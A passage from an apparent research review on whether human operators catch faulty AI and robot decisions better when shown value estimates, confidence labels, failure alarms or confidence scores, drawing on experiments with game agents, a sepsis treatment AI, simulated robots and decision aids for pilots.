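All participants saw the same display, but about half also followed a structured review. The researchers adapted this review from the after-action review, a debriefing method that the US Army developed to assess soldiers' decisions. A facilitator first explains the rules and the agent's objective. For each decision, the reviewer then considers what was supposed to happen, what happened, why, and what to learn from it. At the end, the reviewer draws lessons from all the decisions together.

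In the experiment, people in the review group had to finish one row of the display before starting another. They had to explain each problem they reported and suggest a change, and they could also label the problem. The other group could move around the display freely and only had to mark and describe the problems they found. Both groups examined two of the agent's decisions and could spend 10 to 40 minutes on each.

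| Average per participant | Display only | Display and structured review |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found in the estimated outcomes | 7.5% | 20.8% |
| Faults found in the predicted states | 8.6% | 25.8% |
| All ten faults found | 8.0% | 23.3% |
| Problems reported | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| Reports that matched a known fault | 11.6% | 17.9% |

The percentages are scores. Participants earned half the credit for marking the right place and half for describing the fault correctly. Without the review, people found the equivalent of fewer than one fault in ten, even though every fault was on the screen and finding faults was their only task. With the review, they found the equivalent of between two and three in ten, so the proportion roughly tripled. Khanna and colleagues describe the review group as almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

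The review group also made many more reports that didn't match a known fault. Some repeated a correct report, and others may have described real problems that weren't on the researchers' list. An operator who followed the same procedure would still have to sort through about 13 reports to find two or three of the known faults.

It isn't clear which part of the review helped. People in the review group spent significantly longer on both decisions, so they might have found more faults only because they looked for longer. Those who labelled problems with concepts from the game, arithmetic or AI tended to find more faults, with correlations of about 0.5. The labels may have helped them recognize patterns, or people who understood the display better may have written better labels.

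Several features of the experiment made the faults easier to find than they would be in ordinary use. Participants knew beforehand that the agent would lose the game. The researchers removed most of the search tree and kept the parts that contained the faults. People had rarely found some of the faults in pilot tests, so the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten. An operator watching an agent that is usually right, with no warning of a fault, would probably find fewer.

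Everyone saw the win probabilities, so the comparison measures the benefit of the review, not of the display. It suggests that people need a procedure for examining the numbers, in addition to seeing them. A procedure that takes at least ten minutes per decision is better suited to testing an agent before use, or to investigating a failure, than to approving recommendations as they arrive.

Choosing between agents may be easier than finding a particular fault. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, asked ten people to rank six agents that played a larger, four-in-a-row version of noughts and crosses. The researchers trained one agent and made five worse copies by adding random noise to its neural network. Participants watched the agents play each other and could see each agent's score for every square, which was the agent's estimated chance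 of winning minus its estimated chance of losing.

Two of the ten participants ranked all six agents correctly. On average, participants put 2.9 agents in the right place, while guessing would average one. Seven identified the best agent, and seven identified the worst. Participants had the most trouble ranking the third and fourth agents, understandably, since the third beat the fourth in only 526 of 1,000 games. Every participant saw both the scores and the games, so the experiment can't show whether the scores helped.

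One of the two participants who ranked the agents perfectly complained that the best agent's "gauge of win probability is flawed", because it had earlier missed a chance to guarantee a win. This participant still correctly ranked that agent first, so an agent with a visible fault in its estimates can be better than the alternatives.

### Clinicians who saw treatments ranked by value

Sivaraman and colleagues showed 24 intensive-care clinicians recommendations from their version of the AI Clinician, which learns treatment values from past patients' records. Each clinician thought aloud while choosing treatments for four sepsis patients whose cases came from hospital records. For both intravenous fluids and vasopressors, they could start or increase the treatment, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged.

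Every clinician treated the first patient without AI. For the second, they saw the AI's recommendation as text. For the third, they also saw which measurements had most affected how the AI classified the patient. For the fourth, they saw the recommendation with a bar chart of five treatments ranked by estimated value. The colour of each bar showed how often clinicians had given that treatment to similar patients. The patients appeared in random order, but the displays always came in this order.

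The clinicians' choices fully matched the AI's recommendation about 42% of the time with each of the three AI displays, compared with 33% when they saw no recommendation. With 24 decisions for each display, that difference is two decisions. The clinicians agreed with the AI about as often when they saw the ranked values as when they saw the plain text, but the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial effect.

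An unchanged average agreement rate could also hide a useful effect. Suppose half the recommendations are good and half are bad. Clinicians who follow 42% of each have learned nothing from the display, while clinicians who follow 60% of the good ones and 24% of the bad ones are using it well. Both groups agree with the AI 42% of the time. The researchers can't distinguish between them because nobody knows which recommendations were good for these patients.

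The researchers therefore also compared the clinicians' choices with those that most of the senior doctors in the study had made without AI. Agreement with this majority fell from 63% without AI to an average of 50% with it, although the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 36 decisions made with AI that differed from the majority's choice, only six fully matched the AI's recommendation.

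The clinicians' comments as they worked help to explain this. Twelve of the 24 adapted the AI's recommendations, for example by accepting the fluids but not the vasopressor, or by giving the fluids first and waiting to see whether they worked. Seven ignored the AI in every decision. Three either followed it completely or overruled it, depending on how sure they were, and two followed at least part of its recommendation every time. A chart that ranks whole treatments is of limited use to someone who wants to know which part of a recommendation is wrong.

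Some clinicians misunderstood the ranking. One asked, "This higher score means that they had better outcomes?" and decided to follow the recommendation. But the score was the AI's prediction, not a record of how patients had fared after that dose. Labeling the number as a prediction might have prevented this mistake.

The colours influenced decisions too. One clinician gave up a plan to restart vasopressors after looking at the chart, saying, "Looks like very few people would have gone back on pressors." That clinician was responding to what other doctors had done, not to the estimated value. The chart showed both, so its effect on decisions can't be credited to the values alone.

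Clinicians rated the cases about one point harder on a seven-point scale with the ranked chart than without AI. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the explanations made them consider more factors, especially when the AI contradicted their own judgement. Fatigue may also have contributed, since the chart always came last. The extra thought could be worthwhile if it led clinicians to catch more bad recommendations, but it could also be wasted. Some clinicians who ignored the AI became less confident in decisions they did not change.

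Eleven clinicians said they would next gather more information at the bedside. One explained that if the AI recommended a different amount of fluid than the clinician would, the way to settle it would be to raise the patient's legs, which briefly sends more blood back to the heart, and examine the patient with ultrasound. The AI had no access to the results of such tests, so these tests could reveal a bad recommendation that its value estimate would not.

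## Robots that forecast their own success, and alarms built on the forecast

In the sepsis study, nobody could tell which of the AI's recommendations were good for the patients. Researchers who use simulated robots can see whether a robot reaches its goal or falls into a crater. Some have shown people a robot's forecast of its own success and counted how many missions failed. Others don't display the forecast, but use it to alert a person when it falls too low.

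### From simulated runs to a label

Most of the forecasts people saw in these experiments come from a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. It scores five things that affect how well a robot will do: the likely outcomes of its plan, the quality of the program that made the plan, the accuracy of its model of the world, its understanding of what the user wants, and its past experience.

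The outcome score could simply have been V, the average return that the robot expects. Israelsen and colleagues decided against this partly because designers adjust rewards until the robot behaves well, so the resulting values needn't match what a user cares about. A user might also mind a loss much more than an equal gain. Their score therefore weighs U, the average amount by which simulated returns exceed a threshold that the user sets, against L, the average shortfall. The full formula for the score, which determines the label that the robot reports, is

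score = 2 / (1 + e^(−k log(U/L))) − 1 = (Uᵏ − Lᵏ) / (Uᵏ + Lᵏ)

where k sets how sharply the score changes when gains and losses are nearly balanced. With k = 1, this is the (U − L) / (U + L) used earlier for the parcel robot.

The formula printed in the 2022 paper by Conlon and colleagues omits the minus sign and the logarithm, and both matter. The table applies three versions of the formula, each with a threshold of 0, to the parcel robot's short route, which has a 10% crash risk, and to another route with a 90% risk.

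| Formula | 10% crash risk | 90% crash risk |
|---|---|---|
| As printed in 2022 | −1.00 (very bad) | −0.05 (fair) |
| With the minus sign | 1.00 (very good) | 0.05 (fair) |
| With the minus sign and the logarithm | 0.78 (very good) | −0.81 (very bad) |

Without the minus sign, the better route gets the worse score. The paper's definition would make L negative at this threshold, which has the same effect as restoring the sign, but then no score could be below zero. The experiment's simulations produced "bad" and "very bad" labels, so the researchers' software probably used something close to the last version.

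The labels are also more generous than they sound. With the parcel robot's rewards and a threshold of 0, they correspond to these risks:

| Label | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Very good | Below 12% |
| Good | 12–36% |
| Fair | 36–61% |
| Bad | 61–87% |
| Very bad | Above 87% |

A robot that reports "good confidence" could therefore crash on more than a third of its runs. A dispatcher who must not lose the robot would need a higher threshold or would need to see the crash risk itself. The labels also vary by chance. If the true risk is 10%, about 30% of batches of 100 simulations will contain 12 or more crashes, and in those cases the robot will report "good" when it should report "very good".

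A larger problem is that the outcome score depends on the simulator. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, explain that researchers have studied the score assuming that everything earlier in the process is ideal, including the robot's model of the world. If the simulator contains no craters, the robot will report "very good" however many are on the ground.

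### What people did with the labels

In the 2022 experiment by Conlon and colleagues, 155 people recruited online guided a simulated robot across a grid. Their map showed only the ground near the robot and the areas it had already explored. They could let the robot drive, steer it themselves or abort the mission. Driving into a crater ended the mission in failure. Debris could knock the robot off course only when the robot was driving itself, so steering by hand was safer where debris lay near a crater.

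Participants started each mission with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 if the mission failed, 3 if they aborted it, and 0.1 for every move they made by hand. If the robot had less than a 40% chance of success, they would therefore keep more points on average by aborting than by letting it drive. Steering for 30 moves lost them as many points as aborting.

Every participant completed some missions without a report from the robot. In the other missions, some participants saw labels calculated from the simulations, while the rest saw labels picked at random. The researchers also gave some participants a robot that moved at random half the time instead of following its policy.

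Missions failed significantly less often with the calculated labels than with no report. The paper describes the effect as moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1). But its test statistic of 19.8 from 904 missions gives a V of √(19.8 / 904) = 0.15, which is usually considered small. The test also treats the missions as independent, although each participant contributed about eight, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p < 0.0001 suggests.

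Participants also aborted more missions when they saw a report, so some of the avoided failures were probably aborted missions, not successes. Aborting is still a good result if the robot would otherwise have been lost. But people may also have aborted missions that the robot would have completed, and a count of failures can't show how many.

People rated the robot's capability and reliability slightly higher with the calculated labels than without a report, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.25). Good driving raised both ratings by about one standard deviation. In a companion paper, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) report that self-assessments did increase trust, and that they also improved performance and people's choices about when to take control.

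What participants did matters more here than how they rated their trust. They steered more when the label was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "fair" or better. But Conlon and colleagues also observed that people tended to follow the labels whether or not they were accurate. This is a serious problem for the fourth premise, that operators use the number well. Someone who follows a wrong label will take over from a robot that is doing fine, or let one drive into a crater. The calculated labels seem to have helped because they were usually right, not because participants could recognize the wrong ones.

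One possible remedy is to add a second assessment that estimates whether the robot's prediction of success or failure is correct, as Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023) do in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*. An operator could then ignore a "very good" label that is probably wrong, but would have to rely on the second assessment instead.

The labels may also have helped by revealing the terrain ahead. The researchers calculated the robot's policy from the full layout of each grid, including craters hidden on the participant's map, so a "very bad" label was a warning about the terrain as much as about the robot. Showing participants the craters might have worked as well or better, but no group saw them. An operator who already has the robot's information would probably gain less from its forecast.

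Israelsen and Ahmed summarize an earlier experiment by Israelsen in which 255 people each decided whether to dispatch the doughnut truck on 40 different runs. Some saw the outcome score, the score for the quality of the planning program, or both, expressed as ratings. Seeing either score had a strong positive effect on people's total delivery points. The effect on trust was weaker, and the scores had little effect on how long people took to decide. This task is closer to approving a recommendation, since people chose only whether to let the truck go.

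### Forecasts that change during a mission

A forecast made before the robot starts can go out of date, for example if debris falls across the path. Constantly repeating the simulations would take a lot of computation, so in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023), the robot repeats them only after a surprise. To detect one, it compares what it observes with what the simulations predicted and calculates a surprise index, the total probability of all observations less likely than the actual one.

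Suppose the simulations predicted that the robot would be 10 metres along its path by now, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, but it has only gone 8 metres. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the surprise index is 0.046. With a trigger at 0.05, the robot would run new simulations and update its forecast.

The researchers tested this with 100 simulated delivery attempts for each method. The robot chose whichever of three destinations had the best forecast, and in some tests the obstacles moved after ten steps. In those tests, a robot that updated its forecast made significantly more deliveries than one that kept its original forecast. No people took part, but the result is good evidence for the second premise, because choosing by the forecasts would not have helped unless they were lower for the worse destinations.

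The method is slow when the simulator is realistic. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), checking for surprise took 0.003 seconds, but running new simulations took 46 seconds on average, even with only ten runs per forecast. A less sensitive trigger saved time but left the robot with an outdated forecast for longer.

The same researchers also tried the method on a real robot. In ten demonstrations, a cardboard box blocked the robot's path, and the robot reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove it around the box, after which the robot reported "very good confidence" and finished by itself. This shows that the system works, but it is weak evidence that the system helps people. The supervisor was the paper's first author, and the robot stopped automatically in front of the box, so an attentive person would probably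 have noticed the problem without a report.

The project page *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a better test, in which 21 people had to divide their attention between other tasks and a robot that updates its forecast. The page doesn't give any results yet.

### Calling the operator when the value is low

A robot can also keep its estimate off the screen and call the operator only when the estimate falls below a threshold. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, built such a system for robots that learn by imitating people. A critic estimates the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal, and the system defines risk as

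risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

Because of the discounting, this risk isn't the probability of failure. At γ = 0.99, an action that is certain to lead to success in 100 steps has a Q-value of 0.37 and so a risk of 0.63. But an alarm only needs discrimination, meaning higher risk in dangerous situations than in safe ones, so the risk doesn't have to be calibrated.

The user sets the threshold indirectly, by choosing how often the robot should ask for help. If the user chooses 1%, the threshold is the level of risk that the robot has exceeded in 1% of its past situations. A second alarm goes off in unfamiliar situations. To detect these, the developers train several copies of the policy on different samples of the data and measure how much the copies' proposed actions differ.

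After a person takes over, the robot regains control only when its risk is below the median and its chosen action is close to the person's. Because this condition is stricter than the one for calling the person, control doesn't keep passing back and forth.

Human help can also distort the critic's estimates. If a person keeps rescuing the robot from dangerous situations, those runs succeed, and a critic trained on them will rate the situations as safe. The alarm would then stop going off where the robot most needs help. ThriftyDAgger reduces this problem by calculating the critic's targets from the action the robot itself would take next, even when a person was in control. This is one way to protect the fifth premise, that the number stays informative once people act on it.

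Hoque and colleagues tested the two alarms, separately and together, on a simulated robot that had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg.

| Alarm | Successes without help | Successes with help |
|---|---|---|
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| Unfamiliarity only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Both | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

The robots trained with only one alarm did equally well without help, so their results with help are a reasonable comparison. The alarm that used only the value estimate had the worst result, although with 20 runs each the difference could be due to chance. A likely reason is that the critic is unreliable in situations unlike its training data. The researchers advise trusting the risk estimate only in familiar situations.

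Ten people then supervised three such robots at once. With three of the methods, they played a card-matching game until a robot called them. With the fourth, they watched the robots constantly and decided when to step in. SafeDAgger, an older method, calls a person when it predicts that the robot's action would differ too much from the person's. LazyDAgger is a version of SafeDAgger that keeps the person in control for longer each time.

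| Method | Interventions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant watching | 10.6 | 5.1 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than when people watched them constantly, even though the participants were also playing a game. With SafeDAgger, they completed fewer tasks than under constant watching, so a poor alarm can be worse than none. The experiment doesn't compare an alarm with a display, because the people who watched constantly never saw the risk estimates.

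### Failure detectors for newer robots

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. These models often learn by imitation and have no critic, so developers train a separate failure detector. *SAFE* (2025) describes one that reads the model's internal signals and updates a failure score throughout the run. Its training data need only record whether each run succeeded, not when a failed run started to go wrong. If the score exceeds a threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over.

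*ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) trains a small model to estimate a value from camera images. In the training data, the value of a failed run rises while the robot makes progress and then declines. Adding records of when human operators had stepped in raised the mistake detector's average precision on new runs from 0.38 to 0.82 (roughly, the share of its flags that are correct, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds). The detector flagged 95% of mistakes before the operator reacted.

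The detector could therefore warn operators earlier. But it was trained using mistakes that people noticed, so the result doesn't show that it would find mistakes people miss, which are the ones operators most need an alarm for.

An alarm's timing matters as much as its accuracy. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) measures an alarm's delay as the number of steps since the failure began in the simulator. One robot model in that paper carries out ten actions before it plans again, so if a detector ran only when the model planned, a failure could continue for up to ten actions before the detector could raise an alarm. Some estimates fall too late for any threshold to help. For example, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often dropped sharply only one move before the decisive loss.

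An early alarm is useful only if somebody can fix the problem. *Body and Soul* (2026) cites work by Soddy and colleagues, who predicted a robot's failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably improved its success. *Body and Soul* also identifies recovery as the bottleneck in its own analysis. A skilled person can sometimes do better. In the ring task, human help raised ThriftyDAgger's success rate from 73% to 100%.

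### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 2% of a robot's actions are bad, and that an alarm goes off for 80% of the bad actions and 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 actions, 20 are bad and the alarm catches 16 of them. It also goes off for 49 of the 980 good actions. Only 16 of the 65 alarms are real, or about one in four. In general,

share of alarms that are real = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

where p is the proportion of actions that are bad, h is the proportion of bad actions that the alarm catches, and f is the proportion of good actions that set it off. The same alarm looks very different on better and worse robots:

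| Bad actions | Alarms per 1,000 actions | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 54 | 7% |
| 2% | 65 | 25% |
| 10% | 125 | 64% |
| 61% | 507 | 96% |

The last row uses the failure rate of a real robot in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. The robot failed 25 of 41 attempts at two tasks. On a robot like that, almost every alarm is real. If developers improve the robot until it fails only 2% of the time, the same detector will give mostly false alarms. The false-alarm rate would then have to fall from 5% to 1.6% for half the alarms to be real.

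Repeated checks increase false alarms. If a detector checks a run 20 times, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, 64% of good runs will set it off at least once. Combining two detectors so that either can raise the alarm, as *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does, also increases false alarms. If each caught 60% of failures and had a false-alarm rate of 3%, and their errors were independent, together they would catch 84% of failures but have a false-alarm rate of 5.9%.

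Developers can limit the chance of a false alarm at any point in a run with conformal prediction, which *SAFE* uses to set its threshold. In a simple version, they record the highest failure score in each of 99 successful runs and use the fifth-highest of these scores as the threshold. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of setting off the alarm, if it is similar to the earlier ones. This method doesn't limit the number of missed failures, and the guarantee doesn't hold if the robot moves to a different kind of task.

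A budget like ThriftyDAgger's has the opposite weakness, because it fixes the number of calls no matter how many failures there are. If 2% of actions are bad and the alarm can go off for only 1% of them all, it will miss at least half of the bad ones.

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth answering. Suppose again that the operator loses one point for each check and gains ten for each bad action caught. Answering all 65 alarms gains 160 points and loses 65, for a net gain of 95. Checking all 1,000 actions would give a net loss of 800. But if only 0.5% of actions are bad, answering every alarm gives a net loss of about 14 points, and the operator would be right to ignore the alarms or ask for a higher threshold.

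### Choosing between a display and an alarm

A permanent display lets operators see a gradual decline and decide for themselves when to step in, but they have to keep looking at it. That may be reasonable with one robot on a short mission, but it is hard with three robots or a second task. An alarm frees the operator's attention, but nobody may be watching when it misses a failure.

Suppose a person who watches a robot closely catches half of its bad actions unaided. If an alarm catches 80%, and its misses are independent of the person's, someone who uses the alarm and keeps watching will catch 90%. Someone who stops watching and relies on the alarm will catch 80%. If false alarms then lead that person to answer only half of the alarms, they will catch 40%, which is less than they would catch by watching closely without an alarm. Neither the Conlon experiment, with about eight missions per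 person, nor Hoque's short sessions could show whether people start to ignore alarms after weeks of use.

A graded alarm is a compromise between the two designs: it stays silent most of the time but shows how serious each warning is. The 65 alarms in the example might include 15 urgent ones, 10 of them real, and 50 milder ones, 6 of them real. An operator with time for only 15 checks could answer the urgent alarms and catch 10 bad actions. With a single type of alarm, 15 checks would catch about 4.

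Conlon and colleagues similarly suggest that a label of "fair" confidence could tell operators to watch the robot more closely without taking over. This works only if people treat the labels differently. In the 2022 experiment, how much participants steered differed significantly only between the two lowest labels and the higher ones, so they may have used the five labels much like a simple alarm.

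## How a displayed confidence score changes reliance and accuracy

People who saw a simulated robot's confidence labels tended to follow them whether or not the labels were accurate. Researchers can study this behaviour more closely in experiments with confidence scores, because they know the right answer to every question. A confidence score covers a single answer, not a whole run, so these experiments are mainly relevant to the fourth premise, that operators use the number well.

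### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Reliance is appropriate when the operator follows right recommendations and rejects wrong ones.

| | Operator follows it | Operator rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Recommendation is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, measure the two errors as

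over-reliance = wrong final decisions after wrong recommendations / all wrong recommendations

under-reliance = wrong final decisions after right recommendations / all right recommendations

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 75 are right. If the operator follows 15 of the 25 wrong ones and rejects 6 of the 75 right ones, over-reliance is 60% and under-reliance is 8%. When there are only two possible answers, the two rates determine how many decisions are wrong:

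share of decisions that are wrong = (1 − a) × over-reliance + a × under-reliance

where a is the share of recommendations that are right. Here it is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 21%. Because right recommendations are three times as common as wrong ones, a display that cuts over-reliance by 15 points but raises under-reliance by 5 leaves accuracy exactly where it was.

These rates also count mistakes that the operator would have made alone. If an operator picks a wrong answer and the system then recommends the same one, the case counts as over-reliance even though the recommendation changed nothing. Many experiments therefore ask for an answer before showing the recommendation. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the system's. If someone disagrees with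 30 recommendations out of 100 and switches on 12, the switch fraction is 40% and the agreement fraction is 82%.

Like the clinicians' agreement rates in the sepsis study, these figures don't measure whether people relied on the system in the right cases. Ma and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on the cases where the person and the system initially disagreed. Other researchers check whether people switch to the system's recommendation more often when its score is high. If they do, and high-scoring recommendations are right more often, that is evidence of trust calibration.

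### An experiment with well-calibrated scores

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people online to predict whether a person in American census data from 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and years of education. Next to each fact, they saw how many out of ten people with that attribute earned more than $50,000, which gave them some of the knowledge an expert might have.

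After 20 practice cases with feedback, each participant judged 40 more. They made their own prediction, saw information from the AI, and then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the AI's. They gained five cents for a correct answer and lost two cents for a wrong one, and they learned the result after every case.

Half the participants saw a confidence score, which said the model's prediction was correct "N times out of 10" for similar people. The researchers had checked that these frequencies closely matched the outcomes. They also drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so participants saw many more low-confidence predictions than they would have in a random sample.

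The experiment varied two other things. Half the participants saw the AI's prediction, and the other half decided whether to hand over the case without seeing it. Half of each group worked with a model that did not use marital status, and the researchers told them so. Each of the eight combinations had nine participants.

The score changed reliance as intended. People switched to the AI about equally often at every confidence level without the score, but with it they switched much more often when confidence was above 80% and somewhat less often when it was below 60%. The pattern was the same whether or not they could see the prediction. A smaller follow-up with nine people replaced the score with an explanation of how each attribute had contributed to the prediction, and showed no such pattern.

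Final accuracy did not improve significantly. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. With 36 people on each side of the comparison, random variation alone makes the difference in accuracy uncertain by about three percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a small gain, but it rules out a large one under these conditions.

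### Why better-directed reliance may not help

Zhang and colleagues found that participants were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, though the gap was smaller when the AI was unsure. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. When the AI was very confident, people's initial answers seldom differed from its answers, so switching to the AI's answer more often could correct few errors.

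Suppose a system makes 100 predictions, each with two possible answers. Half have a calibrated confidence score of 90%, and half have a score of 60%. An operator who always follows the system gets 45 + 30 = 75 right. A second operator follows it on the 90% cases and uses their own judgement on the 60% cases.

| Operator's own accuracy on the 60% cases | Right if always following | Right if using own judgement on those cases |
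|---|---|---|
| 55% | 75 | 72.5 |
| 60% | 75 | 75 |
| 70% | 75 | 80 |

The second operator's reliance follows the score perfectly in all three rows, but accuracy rises only in the last row, where the operator is better than the system on the cases where the system is unsure. A recommended answer with a calibrated score of 60% is still more likely to be right than any alternative, unless the operator has another reason to doubt it.

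Equal accuracy leaves room for improvement if the operator and the system make different mistakes. If both are right on 60% of the 50 doubtful cases and their errors are independent, they disagree on 24, and each is right on 12 of those. Someone who could tell which of them was right in each disagreement would get 42 of the 50 cases right instead of 30. The score doesn't help with this, because it is 60% in every case. The operator needs complementary knowledge, which is information that helps in the cases the system gets wrong.

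Telling people about marital status when the model lacked that information did not significantly change how often they relied on the AI. Marital status may have added too little information to matter, since leaving it out lowered the model's accuracy on test data only from 84% to 83%.

People in the experiment also had no way to look for more information. In the example, the system makes 20 of its 25 errors on the 60% cases. An operator with time to check 50 predictions against another source would find 20 errors by checking the 60% cases, compared with about 12 by checking 50 predictions at random. A calibrated score could therefore help an operator who knows less than the system but can order a test or consult a map.

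*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) shows, with a much larger set of questions, how scarce complementary knowledge can be. Its 1,886 questions tested knowledge, factual accuracy, the reading of long documents and the detection of deception. More than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, answered them. The researchers calibrated both sides' confidence, and a program then chose between the human and AI answers.

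The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the majority of human answers on 49.9%. The best combination of the two reached 69.3%, a gain over the AI alone of about four questions out of 952. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it could have raised accuracy to about 78%. The combination missed nearly all of this potential gain because the AI's confidence scores, like the display that always shows 80%, were calibrated but differed little between right and wrong answers.

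The same researchers then selected questions on which the AI was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. The improvement came mainly from people accepting more of the AI's correct suggestions. When the AI was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

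People can add more to an AI's accuracy when they know the task well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the 73% the AI achieved alone. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

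In a medical example from the same review, physical therapists gave an AI information instead of choosing between its answer and their own. They looked at its analysis of each patient and corrected its account of particular features, and the AI then produced a new assessment. These assessments were 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone.

### Pilots and the icing aid

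Aviation provides the best evidence that a changing confidence display can improve performance. Ice can make an aircraft stall, and pilots have little time to work out the right response. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches involving ice. Nine had no decision aid, nine had one that described the icing condition, and nine had one that told them what to do. Either aid helped when its information was accurate, but inaccurate information made pilots do worse than those with no aid, especially if it came as a command.

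McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots would use a decision aid better if they could see its confidence at each moment. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence change as conditions changed.

Pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response if it didn't work. Reversing is closer to catching a bad recommendation than anything in the income experiment, since a pilot who follows wrong advice and then undoes that response has recovered from over-reliance.

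Unlike the people predicting incomes, the pilots were experts. The aircraft's behaviour also gave them new evidence about whether the advice was right, and they could change their response after acting on the advice. A low confidence score may have made them readier to notice that the aircraft wasn't recovering, whereas the people predicting incomes had to make a final choice from the same facts as the AI. The pilot study also compared the confidence score with a display of the aid's overall reliability, so it doesn't show how the score would affect pilots who knew nothing about the aid's accuracy.

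### Confidence in one answer and accuracy overall

An operator may see both a confidence score for the current recommendation and the system's past accuracy. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) tested how 1,224 people combined the two when an AI helped them predict whether a participant in a speed-dating event would want to see a date again. Each person made 20 predictions, learned how accurate they and the AI had been, and then made 20 more.

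The researchers told some people that the AI had been 60% accurate in earlier tests and told others 90%. Some people saw only confidence scores between 50% and 80%, and others saw only scores between 80% and 100%. The table gives the effects, in standard deviations, of the higher stated accuracy and the higher confidence scores during the first 20 predictions, for people whose AI was right on 11 of the 20.

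| | Higher confidence scores | Higher stated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the AI's predictions were right | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.12 (uncertain) | 0.17 |
| Switch fraction | 0.15 (uncertain) | 0.17 |
| Self-reported trust | No evidence of an effect | 0.37 |

Higher confidence scores made people think the AI's predictions were more likely to be right, but had no reliable effect on whether people followed them. Rechkemmer and Yin conclude that the AI's accuracy generally affects people's willingness to follow it more than its confidence does. The first 20 predictions provide only thin evidence for this, because the estimated effects of accuracy and confidence on switching to the AI's answer are almost the same size, and the 95% interval for confidence only just includes zero. After people had learned how the AI did on those predictions, its observed accuracy had a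 larger effect than its confidence on every measure except belief that its predictions were right. People may have relied too much on the observed accuracy, since it came from only 20 predictions.

This result may differ from the strong effect in the income experiment because the two experiments tested different things. In the income experiment, everyone who saw scores saw the full range, and could rely more on a 90% prediction than on a 60% one. In the dating experiment, the researchers compared people who saw only high scores with people who saw only low ones. Someone who sees only scores between 80% and 100% has less reason to treat any of them as a warning. Participants in the income experiment also learned after every case whether the AI had been right, which could have taught them what the scores meant.

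Two other experiments varied the quality of the scores. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, 130 people monitored a program that classified images. They did better when its confidence corresponded more closely to its accuracy than when it was highly confident regardless of its accuracy. That comparison doesn't show whether people do better with the more closely matched scores than with no scores.

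Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, gave people forecasts of rain and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibration reduced the forecasts' expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, but people didn't report trusting them more. Calibration alone didn't bring people's decisions closer to the forecasts either, but also adjusting the forecasts for how people perceive probabilities did. Each version was tested on only 30 people, who saw 20 forecasts each, far too few for them to notice the difference in calibration themselves.

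### The average across many experiments

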